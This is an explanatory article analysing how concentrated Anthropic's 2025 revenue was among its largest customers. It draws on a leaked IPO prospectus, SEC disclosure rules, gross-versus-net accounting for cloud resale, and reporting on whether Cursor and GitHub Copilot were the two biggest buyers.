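# Customer concentration in Anthropic's 2025 revenue

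## What the leaked prospectus and the public filings disclosed

Customer concentration is the share of a company's revenue that comes from its largest customers. Anthropic, a San Francisco company that sells access to its Claude AI models, got nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers. Reuters reported this on 28 September 2026, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, put the year's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, which means the two customers supplied roughly $1.1 billion. The article did not name them.

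Anthropic has released newer figures since the draft. It published its prospectus on 26 October, added results up to 30 September in an amendment on 2 November, and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the company takes in $1.1 billion in about six days. Only the concentration figures for 2026 can show whether it still depends on the same two customers, since they may have grown along with it.

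### What Anthropic sells

Claude models write text and computer code in reply to instructions. Other companies build them into their own products through the API, an interface that lets one program call another, and Anthropic charges these companies by the amount of text the models process. People and businesses can also pay for a subscription to use Claude in Anthropic's own apps. Customers can pay either way for Claude Code, a programming agent that reads through a software project, edits the files and runs commands. Some customers buy access to Claude through the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell the models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

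Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated their share at 80% in June, before Anthropic had published any accounts. The two customers in the draft must also be businesses, and unusually large ones. Rijo reports that, according to the amended prospectus, about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the twelve months to 30 September 2026. The two in the draft brought in an average of more than $500 million each in 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller.

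### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

The "nearly a quarter" figure is a share of recognised revenue, which is revenue counted under accounting rules for a stated period. A company recognises revenue as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a subscriber pays $240 on 1 December for a year of Claude, $20 counts as revenue in that calendar year and $220 in the next.

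Fast-growing companies often prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, usually one month, scaled up to a year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $4 billion in the past twelve months. Run-rate indicates the current pace of revenue fairly well, but it can differ greatly from what customers have paid so far.

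Press coverage of Anthropic has confused run-rate with recognised revenue. Quartz (2026) compared a run-rate of $47 billion, which the company disclosed in May 2026, with "$10 billion in annual revenue" for the year before. Recognised revenue for 2025 was less than half of that $10 billion, which may also have been a run-rate. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), and $1.382 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo. That leaves about $2.04 billion of the year's total for the fourth quarter, or $8.2 billion at an annual rate. Sales were climbing quickly, so December's revenue multiplied by twelve could well have been close to $10 billion.

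The mix-up matters because the customers' calculated share depends on the denominator. Dividing the two customers' $1.1 billion by $10 billion lowers their combined share to 11%.

### From confidential draft to listing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, usually on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and the "risk factors" that could hurt shareholders. US rules let a company submit a draft in confidence, so that SEC staff can comment before anyone else reads it. The company must then file publicly at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

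Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 1 June 2026 that it had "confidentially submitted" such a draft. The company had not yet set a price or a number of shares. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report of a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025, based on documents that Bloomberg News had seen. Reuters published a fuller account, which included the two customers, on 28 September.

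The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed four weeks later and was dated 26 October. Its cover left the price and number of shares blank and carried a standard warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Its interim accounts ended at 30 June. The filing confirmed the leaked revenue figures and added figures for earlier and later periods. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024, $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic cautioned that it did not expect growth to continue at comparable rates.

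The amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculated that revenue had grown about 47% from the previous quarter, down from about 144% in the second quarter. These interim accounts are unaudited, unlike full-year accounts. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The stock began trading two days later, after the shares sold for $83 each, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

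### What the draft reported for 2025

Revenue rose 1,088% in 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Applied to the $386 million of 2024, that gives $4.585 billion. (A rise of 1,088% means the new figure is 11.88 times the old one, hence the "12-fold" growth in most headlines.)

Operating expenses came to $12.65 billion, or about $2.76 for every dollar of revenue. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of that, three times the 2024 amount. The operating loss was $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024.

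The table sets these results beside the 2026 figures from the public filings, in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | 8.3 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | 42.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 | 80.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 0.57 | 23.3 |

About $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025 was an accounting charge for a rise in the estimated value of financing that could later convert into shares. Such a charge grows as investors value the company more highly and isn't calculated from customer payments, so the net loss is weak evidence of who buys Claude or how reliably they will keep buying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to a similar charge, a revaluation of notes that convert into shares, and reports positive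 cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

The Reuters report has only one sentence on customers. According to it, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and Anthropic warned in its risk factors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contracts and could cut or stop their spending.

Wang does not report that the two customers could leave at any time, though they may be able to. The warning covers "many" of the largest clients, which may or may not include these two. Companies also write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they include some risks they think unlikely. The revenue share is better evidence because it describes payments that Anthropic had already counted. The warning does establish that contracts don't guarantee a good part of the revenue from large customers.

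### What Reuters saw and what other outlets added

Much of the coverage in the following days came from writers who had not read the draft. For example, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) states that its publisher, The Next Web, had not seen the document and that Reuters did not name the customers. A dozen outlets repeating "nearly a quarter" therefore do not confirm the original report.

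The Financial Times published its own details on the same evening as Reuters. Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, credits the newspaper with a figure of $11.5 billion for second-quarter 2026 sales. A draft that Anthropic submitted on 1 June could not have contained the total for a quarter ending on 30 June, so the newspaper presumably had a later version or another source. The figure was still about right, since the public filing gave $11,555 million.

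Other additions need more care. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives each of the two customers a 12% share, a detail missing from the Reuters text of 28 September. Citing the news site The Information, the article also reports some investors' guess that the customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and makes clear that this is speculation. It also states that many large customers "apart from these two" had signed no long-term agreement, which implies that the two had, but nothing in Wang's report supports that.

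Deutscher makes a different kind of mistake by claiming that computing infrastructure accounted for more than 91% of the operating loss. Computing cost $7.33 billion, which is 91% of the $8.06 billion loss, but a loss is what remains after revenue has covered part of the costs, so expressing one cost as a percentage of it isn't useful. Computing was 58% of operating expenses.

Reuters also made an error when it first reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing "in coming year". Its follow-up the next day, as Dina relays it, spread the sum over a decade. An error that large in a summary of a very long document is a reason to be careful with the customer figure, which Reuters also paraphrased. "Nearly a quarter" is not an exact percentage, and it is unclear whether "customer" means the company that uses Claude or the cloud company that resells it.

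## How the filing counts a customer and its share of revenue

US accounting rules define who counts as one customer and how large a share of revenue a customer must account for before a company has to report it. They also allowed the draft prospectus to give two customers' shares without naming them, and they determine whether a cloud company that resells Claude is itself the customer.

### The 10% rule

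The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting standards that the SEC requires American companies to follow. *Disclosure Of Major Customers In The Health Care Industry* (McEwen, 1990) recounts that the board recognised in 1979 that relying on a few large buyers could badly hurt a business. The board therefore required companies to disclose any customer that contributed 10% or more of revenue. The same threshold is now in ASC 280, the standard on how a company breaks down its results by line of business, region and customer.

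A company with such a customer must disclose that fact, the amount of revenue from each one, and which business segments earned it. Fatskills, an accountancy exam practice site, has a card with the rule in almost those words. Many companies give a percentage, which a reader can convert to dollars.

Companies under common control count as a single customer. If three subsidiaries of one parent each account for 4% of a supplier's revenue, the supplier reports one customer at 12%, because one set of executives could end all three contracts. Each government also counts as one customer, no matter how many of its agencies buy. Either of Anthropic's two customers could therefore be a corporate group with several products that use Claude. A customer's share also combines its purchases across sales channels, so a group that supplied 7% of revenue directly and 5% through a cloud company would be a 12%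 customer.

The threshold is a percentage of a company's revenue, and for Anthropic in 2025 it was about $459 million. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, had revenue of $13.07 billion that year. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, attributes $867 million of that to the Japanese investment company SoftBank and $303 million to Microsoft, based on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. SoftBank brought OpenAI far more revenue than either large customer brought Anthropic, but it accounted for only 6.6% of OpenAI's total, which is below the threshold.

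### Why the draft could leave out the names

*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), published three days after Anthropic announced its confidential submission, listed questions that only the filing could answer. One was customer concentration, "which Regulation S-K requires naming above 10% of revenue". Regulation S-K sets out what an SEC filing must contain besides the accounts. Smalera may have meant only that the filing must mention the concentration. If he meant that the filing must name the customers, the claim was out of date.

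Item 101 of the regulation, which covers the description of the business, used to require companies to name any customer that supplied at least 10% of revenue if losing that customer would seriously harm the company. The SEC dropped that requirement when it rewrote the item in 2020. Companies now have to discuss dependence on certain customers where this matters to an understanding of the business, and they decide what the discussion needs to include.

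| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must give | Customer's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASC 280 | A customer supplies 10% or more of revenue | The fact, the amount and the segment | Optional |
| Item 101 before the 2020 change | A customer supplies 10% or more, and its loss would seriously harm the company | A description of the dependence | Required |
| Item 101 since the 2020 change | Dependence on certain customers is material | A description of the dependence | Not expressly required |

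Before the filing became public, Cape Fear Advisors wrote that the accounting rules would let Anthropic report a customer at a tenth of sales without naming it. The draft did this for two customers.

Anthropic still faces some pressure to name its major customers. SEC rules also require companies to add any material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading, and the agency's staff can ask for more when they review a draft. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes in its guide to segment reporting that the staff often question companies about their disclosures on major customers. If they ask Anthropic such questions, the letters should eventually become public. The SEC released its correspondence with the rocket company SpaceX on 13 July 2026, a month after its shares began trading. The same interval would put the release of Anthropic's letters in the second half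 of December.

A customer's name can also become public when a company files a contract as material. In the SpaceX letters, SEC staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic this way. SpaceX had disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month, more than Anthropic's two largest customers together brought in during all of 2025. The filing requirement mostly covers contracts on which a business substantially depends, such as one to sell the major part of its output, and a customer that provides 12% of revenue falls well short of that.

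Companies usually cite competitive harm as their reason for withholding a customer's name. A rival that learned the customer's name and spending would know whom to approach and what the business was worth. But managers may also want to keep investors from looking closely at a weakness. In *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, Akamah tried to separate these motives using sales data on more than a million private US firms. The paper warns that withholding a name does not by itself show a real risk of competitive harm, although many firms have obtained exemptions from disclosure by claiming one. Anthropic's silence likewise reveals little about its reasons, and the customers may also have insisted on confidentiality in their contracts.

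A customer left unnamed in a filing can sometimes be identified from another document. Broadcom, a chip company, guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic leases. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom's SEC filing referred only to "a customer", but its press release about the financing named Anthropic.

### Two customers at 12% each

The 12% shares that 程 reported appear to come from a Reuters follow-up on the same draft, known from Chinese retellings. 龙's article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, credits Reuters. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026) has the same numbers but credits only "foreign media". Because the two articles share an origin, their agreement shows only that they copied the numbers correctly.

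A subheading in 龙's article also claims that the two customers have no long-term contracts, but the draft's warning applied only to "many" of the largest clients.

At 12% of $4.585 billion, each customer brought in about $550 million. Because the 12% is rounded, each customer's share could be anywhere from 11.5% to just under 12.5%, or $527 million to $573 million. Together the two brought in between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion, or 23% to 25% of revenue, which fits "nearly a quarter". The amounts from the two customers differed by at most about $46 million.

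These two shares are not enough to show that the customer base is "highly concentrated", as 金融界 concludes from them, because the other 76% of revenue could come from thousands of buyers or only a handful.

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, makes the gap visible. To calculate it, square each customer's percentage share and add up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring each customer's percentage share of revenue gives large customers extra weight. A company with a single customer scores 100² = 10,000, and one with 100 equal customers scores 100. Anthropic's two known customers contribute 12² + 12² = 288.

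If everyone else was tiny, the other customers add almost nothing and the index stays at about 288. The upper limit follows from the 10% rule. Assuming that Anthropic reported every customer it had to, each of the others supplied less than 10%. The index is highest when as few customers as possible make up the remaining 76%, which means seven at just under 10% and one at about 6%. They add 7 × 10² + 6² = 736, for a total of 1,024. (Rounding in the two 12% shares stretches the range slightly, to between 265 and 1,038.)

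Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same score. For Anthropic, that is about 35 customers at the low end of the index range and about 10 at the high end. Losing one of 35 equal customers would cut a company's revenue by about 3%, compared with 10% for losing one of 10.

The revenue split narrows the range a little. According to 金融界, subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, or 17% of revenue, and customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion. If all the subscribers were small, the large customers' revenue must come from the other 83%, which lowers the upper limit to about 865. This is only a rough correction, because some big companies buy subscriptions for their staff.

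### Sales through cloud platforms

A business that already rents computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can order Claude there without a separate account and payment arrangement. The cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to figures that 龙 credits to Reuters, such sales came to $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Nearly all of the 2025 sales must have gone through Amazon and Google, since Anthropic signed its cloud agreement with Microsoft only in November of that year.

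EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites the public S-1 for the same 11% share in 2023 and for a later figure, 48% in the first half of 2026. Applying the percentages to the company's revenue gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Platform share | Sales through platforms | Other sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 41 | 11% | 5 | 36 |
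| 2024 | 386 | 32% | 124 | 262 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 47% | 2,160 | 2,425 |
| January to June 2026 | 16,286 | 48% | 7,817 | 8,469 |

Platform sales grew about 17-fold in 2025 and other sales about ninefold. In the first half of 2026 both grew at nearly the same pace, so the shift towards the platforms almost stopped.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the platforms about $351 million in fees for 2025, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of sales.

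For accounting purposes, a customer is the party that contracts with a company for its goods or services. 金融界 reports that Anthropic signs contracts directly with users even when a cloud company collects the money, so reselling Claude does not make Amazon or Google the customer. 程 makes the same distinction and adds that more than 100,000 customers run Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The 10% rule applies to each of those customers separately.

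The reported shares also imply that the draft counts the users behind the platforms as customers, rather than the platforms themselves. If the two 12% customers were Amazon and Google in their role as resellers, their shares would add up to about 47%, not 24%.

This does not rule out Amazon and Google altogether. According to 金融界, the draft notes that the cloud companies are also Anthropic customers, and what a cloud company buys for its own products counts towards its share.

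The two customers may have bought through Amazon or Google, in which case some or all of their 24% is already part of the 47%. Revenue that depended on a 10% customer, a platform or both was therefore between 47% and 71% of the total. It was 47% if both customers bought only through platforms, and 71% if neither did.

Dependence on a platform carries different risks from dependence on a customer. When a customer leaves, Anthropic loses that customer's demand. If a platform stopped selling Claude, its users would still want it and could sign up with Anthropic directly or through another cloud, though some wouldn't bother. But one platform's decision would affect many users at once.

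A platform can also harm Anthropic without dropping Claude. According to the draft, cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how hard they sell its models and how they allocate computing. They also sell competing models. 程 points out that if they pushed Claude aside, they would lose fees and annoy their own customers. That is a fair reason to doubt that they would do so abruptly, but it is a weaker safeguard against a gradual shift in what their sales staff recommend.

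The platforms also hold some of Anthropic's cash for a time. At the end of 2025, customers owed the company $909 million that it had already billed. Third parties were responsible for collecting 60% of that, about $545 million, up from a 42% share a year earlier. If platforms also made 47% of sales in the fourth quarter, $545 million was about seven weeks of that quarter's platform sales. A dispute with one cloud company could delay a large sum even if every user had paid on time, and Anthropic lists this among its risks.

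The platforms' share of unpaid bills was higher than their share of sales. One likely reason is that many subscribers pay by card in advance and so never owe Anthropic anything.

### Gross and net accounting

When a company spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, about $84 reaches Anthropic. Under gross accounting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 selling cost. Under net accounting, it records $84 of revenue and no selling cost. The choice doesn't affect Anthropic's operating loss, but it changes Anthropic's revenue and therefore every customer's share of that revenue.

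Under ASC 606, the accounting standard on revenue, the party that controls a service just before the buyer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price. A party that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and records only its fee. In doubtful cases, it helps to consider who is mainly responsible for delivering what the buyer ordered, who bears the risk of unsold stock, and who sets the price. Stock hardly matters for text that a model produces on request, so the main considerations are delivery and price. According to 金融界, Anthropic records the full value of marketplace contracts because it sets the price and delivers the service.

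OpenAI does the opposite with its sales through Microsoft. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) explains that OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider when a customer buys OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, so it counts only its own cut, about 20 cents of each dollar. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* is more cautious, describing gross accounting for "some" of Anthropic's cloud sales and net accounting for "certain" sales by OpenAI.

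OpenAI told its investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June 2026 Reuters report that both 龙 and 金融界 recount. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice and recorded sales gross because it was the principal.

OpenAI's figure of "billions" is too high for calendar 2025. Taking the platforms' $351 million out of revenue lowers it by 7.7%, to $4.234 billion. The claim better fits the $47 billion run-rate that Anthropic had announced in late May. If 48% of that went through platforms at 16 cents per dollar, the fees came to about $3.6 billion a year. OpenAI may well have meant the run-rate, but a reader who applies its complaint to the 2025 accounts will subtract too much.

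Applying Patience's 20-cent example to Anthropic would be a similar mistake. OpenAI's cut is 20 cents per dollar under its contract with Microsoft, while Anthropic keeps about 84 cents under its own arrangements. Counting only 20 cents per dollar of Anthropic's platform sales would remove $1.73 billion from its 2025 revenue. Because the companies' contracts differ as well as their accounting, no single conversion makes their revenues comparable.

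Anthropic has the stronger argument under the accounting rules. If it sets the price, signs the contract and delivers the service, the test calls for gross accounting. Patience considers both companies' positions defensible and expected the SEC to look closely at this point. The $4.6 billion revenue figure in the leaked draft also appeared in the public filing, so the SEC's review evidently did not force a change to net accounting. The SEC does not certify the accounts it reviews, so this isn't an endorsement. OpenAI is still right that investors shouldn't compare the two revenue totals without adjustment.

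The revenue total shrinks to $4.234 billion in every case, but the effect on each of the two large customers' shares depends on how that customer bought. If it bought directly, it still counts for its full $550 million, so its share rises from 12% to 13%. If it bought through a platform, it counts for only about $461 million after the fee, so its share falls to 11%.

| How the two customers bought | First customer, net | Second customer, net | Together |
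| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both directly | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| One directly, one through a platform | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Both through platforms | 11% | 11% | 22% |

These shares assume that large customers' purchases carried the average fee. If the platforms charged less on very large contracts, a customer that bought through them would account for between 11% and 13% of revenue. The dispute therefore changes the combined share by at most two percentage points, and both customers stay above the 10% threshold.

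Counting revenue net instead of gross could change whether a customer near the 10% threshold is disclosed. A customer that supplied 10.5% of gross revenue through a platform would fall to 9.5% of net revenue and drop out of the disclosure, while a direct buyer at 9.5% of gross revenue would rise to 10.3% and be included.

The list would change far more if Anthropic adopted OpenAI's view of who provides the service, because the platforms would become the customers. Together they would account for about 43% of net revenue. If Amazon and Google made nearly all of those sales, the larger of the two would account for at least a fifth of net revenue. A company that bought Claude only through a platform would no longer count as Anthropic's customer, however much it spent.

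## Which companies the two customers may be

None of the reports on the leaked draft named the two customers, and Anthropic did not have to name them in its public filing. The 2026 profile of Anthropic by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, quotes customer figures from the amended filing, including the share of the five largest buyers, but does not name any customers.

Reporters sometimes later identify a customer that a company's accounts leave unnamed. In its accounts, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX had already disclosed the monthly price of its computing contract with Anthropic, which made the match easier to check. The evidence on Anthropic's two customers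 is weaker. Most of it dates from the summer of 2025, and it points to two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change code at the user's request. Its maker, Anysphere, was an independent start-up in 2025. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Both products let users choose among models from several companies, and Anysphere and GitHub pay those companies for what their users consume.

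### What the 2025 reports established

The Information's *Anthropic Revenue Pace Nears $5 Billion in Run-Up to Mega Round* (2025), a newsletter of 31 July, reports that Anthropic's run-rate had reached $4 billion earlier that month and that about $1.2 billion of it came from the two largest customers. The newsletter attributes this to one unnamed person. It says it is "not clear who those customers are", but that some investors think they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

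Eight days later, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* reported the guess as fact. It named Cursor and GitHub Copilot as the source of approximately $1.2 billion of the $4 billion, "according to sources familiar with the matter". VentureBeat may have had its own sources, since its article contains details missing from the newsletter, such as a tripling in the number of eight- and nine-figure deals that Anthropic signed in 2025. But the two sums are identical to The Information's, and an archived copy in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Customer Concentration* shows that VentureBeat linked to the newsletter in its opening sentence. The article does not indicate that anyone at Anthropic, Anysphere or Microsoft confirmed the names.

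Later writers repeated the claim without mentioning even the anonymous sources. Shopifreaks' *Top 1% of customers generate 80% of enterprise revenue* (2026) describes Cursor and Copilot as "together driving roughly $1.2 billion" of Anthropic's revenue and cites only VentureBeat. By then the claim was more than a year old, and no one had added new evidence for it.

In August 2025, *Anthropic's Platform Dilemma* (Cuofano, 2025) put the revenue from Cursor and GitHub Copilot at $1.4 billion. This doesn't necessarily contradict The Information's figure of $1.2 billion, because Anthropic's run-rate was approaching $5 billion by the end of July. If revenue from the two customers had grown at the same rate as Anthropic's, it would have reached about $1.5 billion.

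The evidence for Cursor is better than the evidence for Copilot. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* relays a 1 July 2025 report by The Information, published before the newsletter about the two customers, that Cursor was among Anthropic's biggest customers. This was The Information's own statement, not an investor's guess, though "among the biggest" could still mean third or fifth. Another newsletter from the same week, The Information's *It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* (2025), described Cursor's growth as directly contributing to Anthropic's.

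### How 30% and 24% can both be right

The two customers account for 30% of revenue in The Information's figures ($1.2 billion out of $4 billion) and about 24% in the draft prospectus ($1.1 billion). The two sums measure different things because The Information's is run-rate revenue, based on roughly $100 million a month in early July, while the prospectus's is recognised revenue for the whole year.

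Anthropic earned about three times as much in the second half of 2025 as in the first, so a customer's share of second-half revenue has more effect on its share of the full year. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, show what the second half must have looked like if the two customers supplied 30% of revenue throughout the first.

| Period in 2025 | Anthropic's revenue | From the two customers | Share |
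| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | 1,160 | 348 (assumed) | 30% |
| July to December | 3,425 | 752 | 22% |
| Full year | 4,585 | 1,100 | 24% |

The $752 million for the second half works out to about $125 million a month, a quarter more than in early July. So the two customers could have kept increasing their spending while their share fell, because everyone else's spending rose faster. This is plausible, since Anthropic's run-rate without the two customers was already 11 times as high in early July as a year earlier, according to The Information.

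If their spending had stayed at $100 million a month instead, their total for the year would have been $948 million, or 21% of revenue. If their share had stayed at 30% all year, the total would have been almost $1.4 billion. The draft's figure lies between these two amounts, as one would expect if both reports describe the same two customers. This doesn't prove that they do, because a company that signed up for large volumes in the autumn could have overtaken one of July's top two by December.

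VentureBeat also wrote that the two customers accounted for "nearly a quarter" of Anthropic's income. Reuters used the same words 13 months later by coincidence. VentureBeat seems to have divided the $1.2 billion from early July by the $5 billion run-rate from the end of the month, which gives 24%. Dividing figures from the same date gives 30%. The matching phrase is therefore not evidence that VentureBeat had seen the accounts or named the right customers.

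### Whether Cursor could have spent $550 million

Each of the two customers brought in about $550 million in 2025, an average of $46 million a month. That is large relative to Cursor's revenue, which makes it harder to identify Cursor as one of the two. Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at $500 million as of May 2025, or about $42 million a month. Even if Cursor had paid Anthropic all of its May revenue, that would have been less than the monthly average.

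Cursor was growing fast, though, so its revenue for the year depends on its growth rate. Each estimate below starts from May's $42 million and applies an illustrative, constant monthly growth rate to the months before and after.

| Growth per month | Cursor's 2025 revenue | Share needed to pay Anthropic $550 million | Annualised revenue in December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $609 million | 90% | $1.0 billion |
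| 15% | $691 million | 80% | $1.3 billion |
| 20% | $795 million | 69% | $1.8 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 14% a month between the third and fourth quarters, so the middle row already assumes that Cursor grew as quickly as Anthropic. If Cursor spent only half its revenue on Claude, it would have had to grow by about 30% every month and reach annualised revenue above $3 billion by December.

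An AI coding start-up in 2025 could conceivably have spent 80% or 90% of its revenue with one supplier, though this would be absurd for an ordinary software company. The Information's early July newsletter said that Cursor's gross margins, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, were "probably not great right now", and that Cursor was racing to improve them by reducing its use of Anthropic's models. Cursor would have had little reason to hurry if Claude had been a minor expense. Anysphere could also have used investors' money to pay more than it earned for a while.

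Two facts count against Cursor being one of the two customers. It also bought models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Claude was only part of its model spending. In August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, Cursor switched its default model from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, according to Sacra, and many users never change a default. If the calculation above is right, the two customers together spent more per month in the second half of the year than in early July, which is less likely if one of them had just made a rival's model its default. But programmers could still select Claude, and perhaps enough of them did to keep Cursor's spending on it high.

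The July figures raise the same problem. If the two customers were equally large in July, each was paying at a rate of $600 million a year, 20% more than Cursor's entire annualised revenue in May. Growth of 10% a month would have brought Cursor's annualised revenue to about $605 million by July, barely enough to cover those payments. Cursor may have been the smaller customer in July, but the difference between the two over the full year was at most about $46 million.

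So Cursor only just passes the test, and only if it spent most of its revenue on Claude and kept doing so after August. Anysphere's 2025 accounts would settle this, but they may never be published. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere for $60 billion, and SEC rules require a listed company to publish separate accounts for a business it buys only if the purchase is large relative to the buyer, generally above 20% by one of several measures. The price was about 3% of the valuation SpaceX sought when it listed.

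### Whether Microsoft could have spent $550 million

Microsoft could afford the bill easily. The doubt is whether it needed that much Claude.

If GitHub Copilot was one source of the spending, the customer in Anthropic's accounts would be Microsoft as a whole, since companies under common control count as one customer. Copilot's purchases would be added to whatever Microsoft bought for its Office programs and its own engineers.

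GitHub Copilot is the largest known item. 程 recalls that GitHub began bringing Claude into Copilot in 2024, opened Claude 3.5 Sonnet to all Copilot users and later extended its coverage, so GitHub could have been buying Claude for the whole of 2025. Office can account for much less of the year's total, because Microsoft didn't begin offering Claude in its Office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, until September 2025.

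Microsoft was also a customer, as its engineers used Claude Code. Stockopedia's *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story* cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft was cutting back on the tool in 2026 because costs were rising faster than its budgets. A company that large doesn't usually ration a tool that costs it very little, so the bill was probably noticeable. But the article doesn't give the amount, and the cutback came after 2025.

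None of these reports gives a figure for Microsoft's spending in 2025. The only available estimate comes from subtraction and assumes that the investors guessed correctly. If the two customers were paying $1.2 billion a year in July, and Cursor paid no more than the $500 million to $600 million it was then earning, Microsoft was paying at least $600 million to $700 million. Because this estimate depends on the investors' guess, it isn't evidence that Microsoft spent that much.

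Other facts suggest a smaller bill. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, as VentureBeat notes, and could use OpenAI's models for the same work. Copilot users could choose GPT or Google's Gemini instead of Claude. Microsoft had to pay an outside supplier that competed with OpenAI for every request that went to Claude.

A market estimate in The Information's July newsletter casts doubt on both names. Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, put the market for AI code generation at $1.9 billion and Anthropic's share at 42%, or about $800 million, including sales to coding tools such as Cursor. Yet two coding tools were supposedly paying $1.2 billion a year. Either Menlo was measuring an earlier or narrower market, or at least one of the two customers was buying Claude for something other than code. The first explanation is more likely. Menlo based its estimate on a survey of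 150 technical leaders, and spending on AI models was more than doubling every six months, so a total that was a few months old would have been much too low.

Microsoft's own accounts are unlikely to show the figure, because an expense of $550 million is too small for a company of its size to list separately. A leak, a lawsuit or a statement by either company could reveal the figure.

### Why an article named SpaceX and Microsoft

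An October 2026 article identified the two customers as SpaceX and Microsoft and put their share of revenue at a fifth. No known passage of the draft prospectus supports either name. Most likely, the writer took the 2025 guess of Cursor and GitHub Copilot from older reports and replaced each product with its current owner.

Naming Microsoft in place of GitHub is correct because Microsoft owned GitHub throughout 2025, but SpaceX did not yet own Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. When SpaceX filed to go public on 20 May 2026, it held only an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, with a $10 billion fee if it chose not to, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *SpaceX S-1 Discloses $45B Anthropic Compute Deal and $60B Cursor Option*. Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June, days after its listing. The purchase took effect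 on 14 August 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

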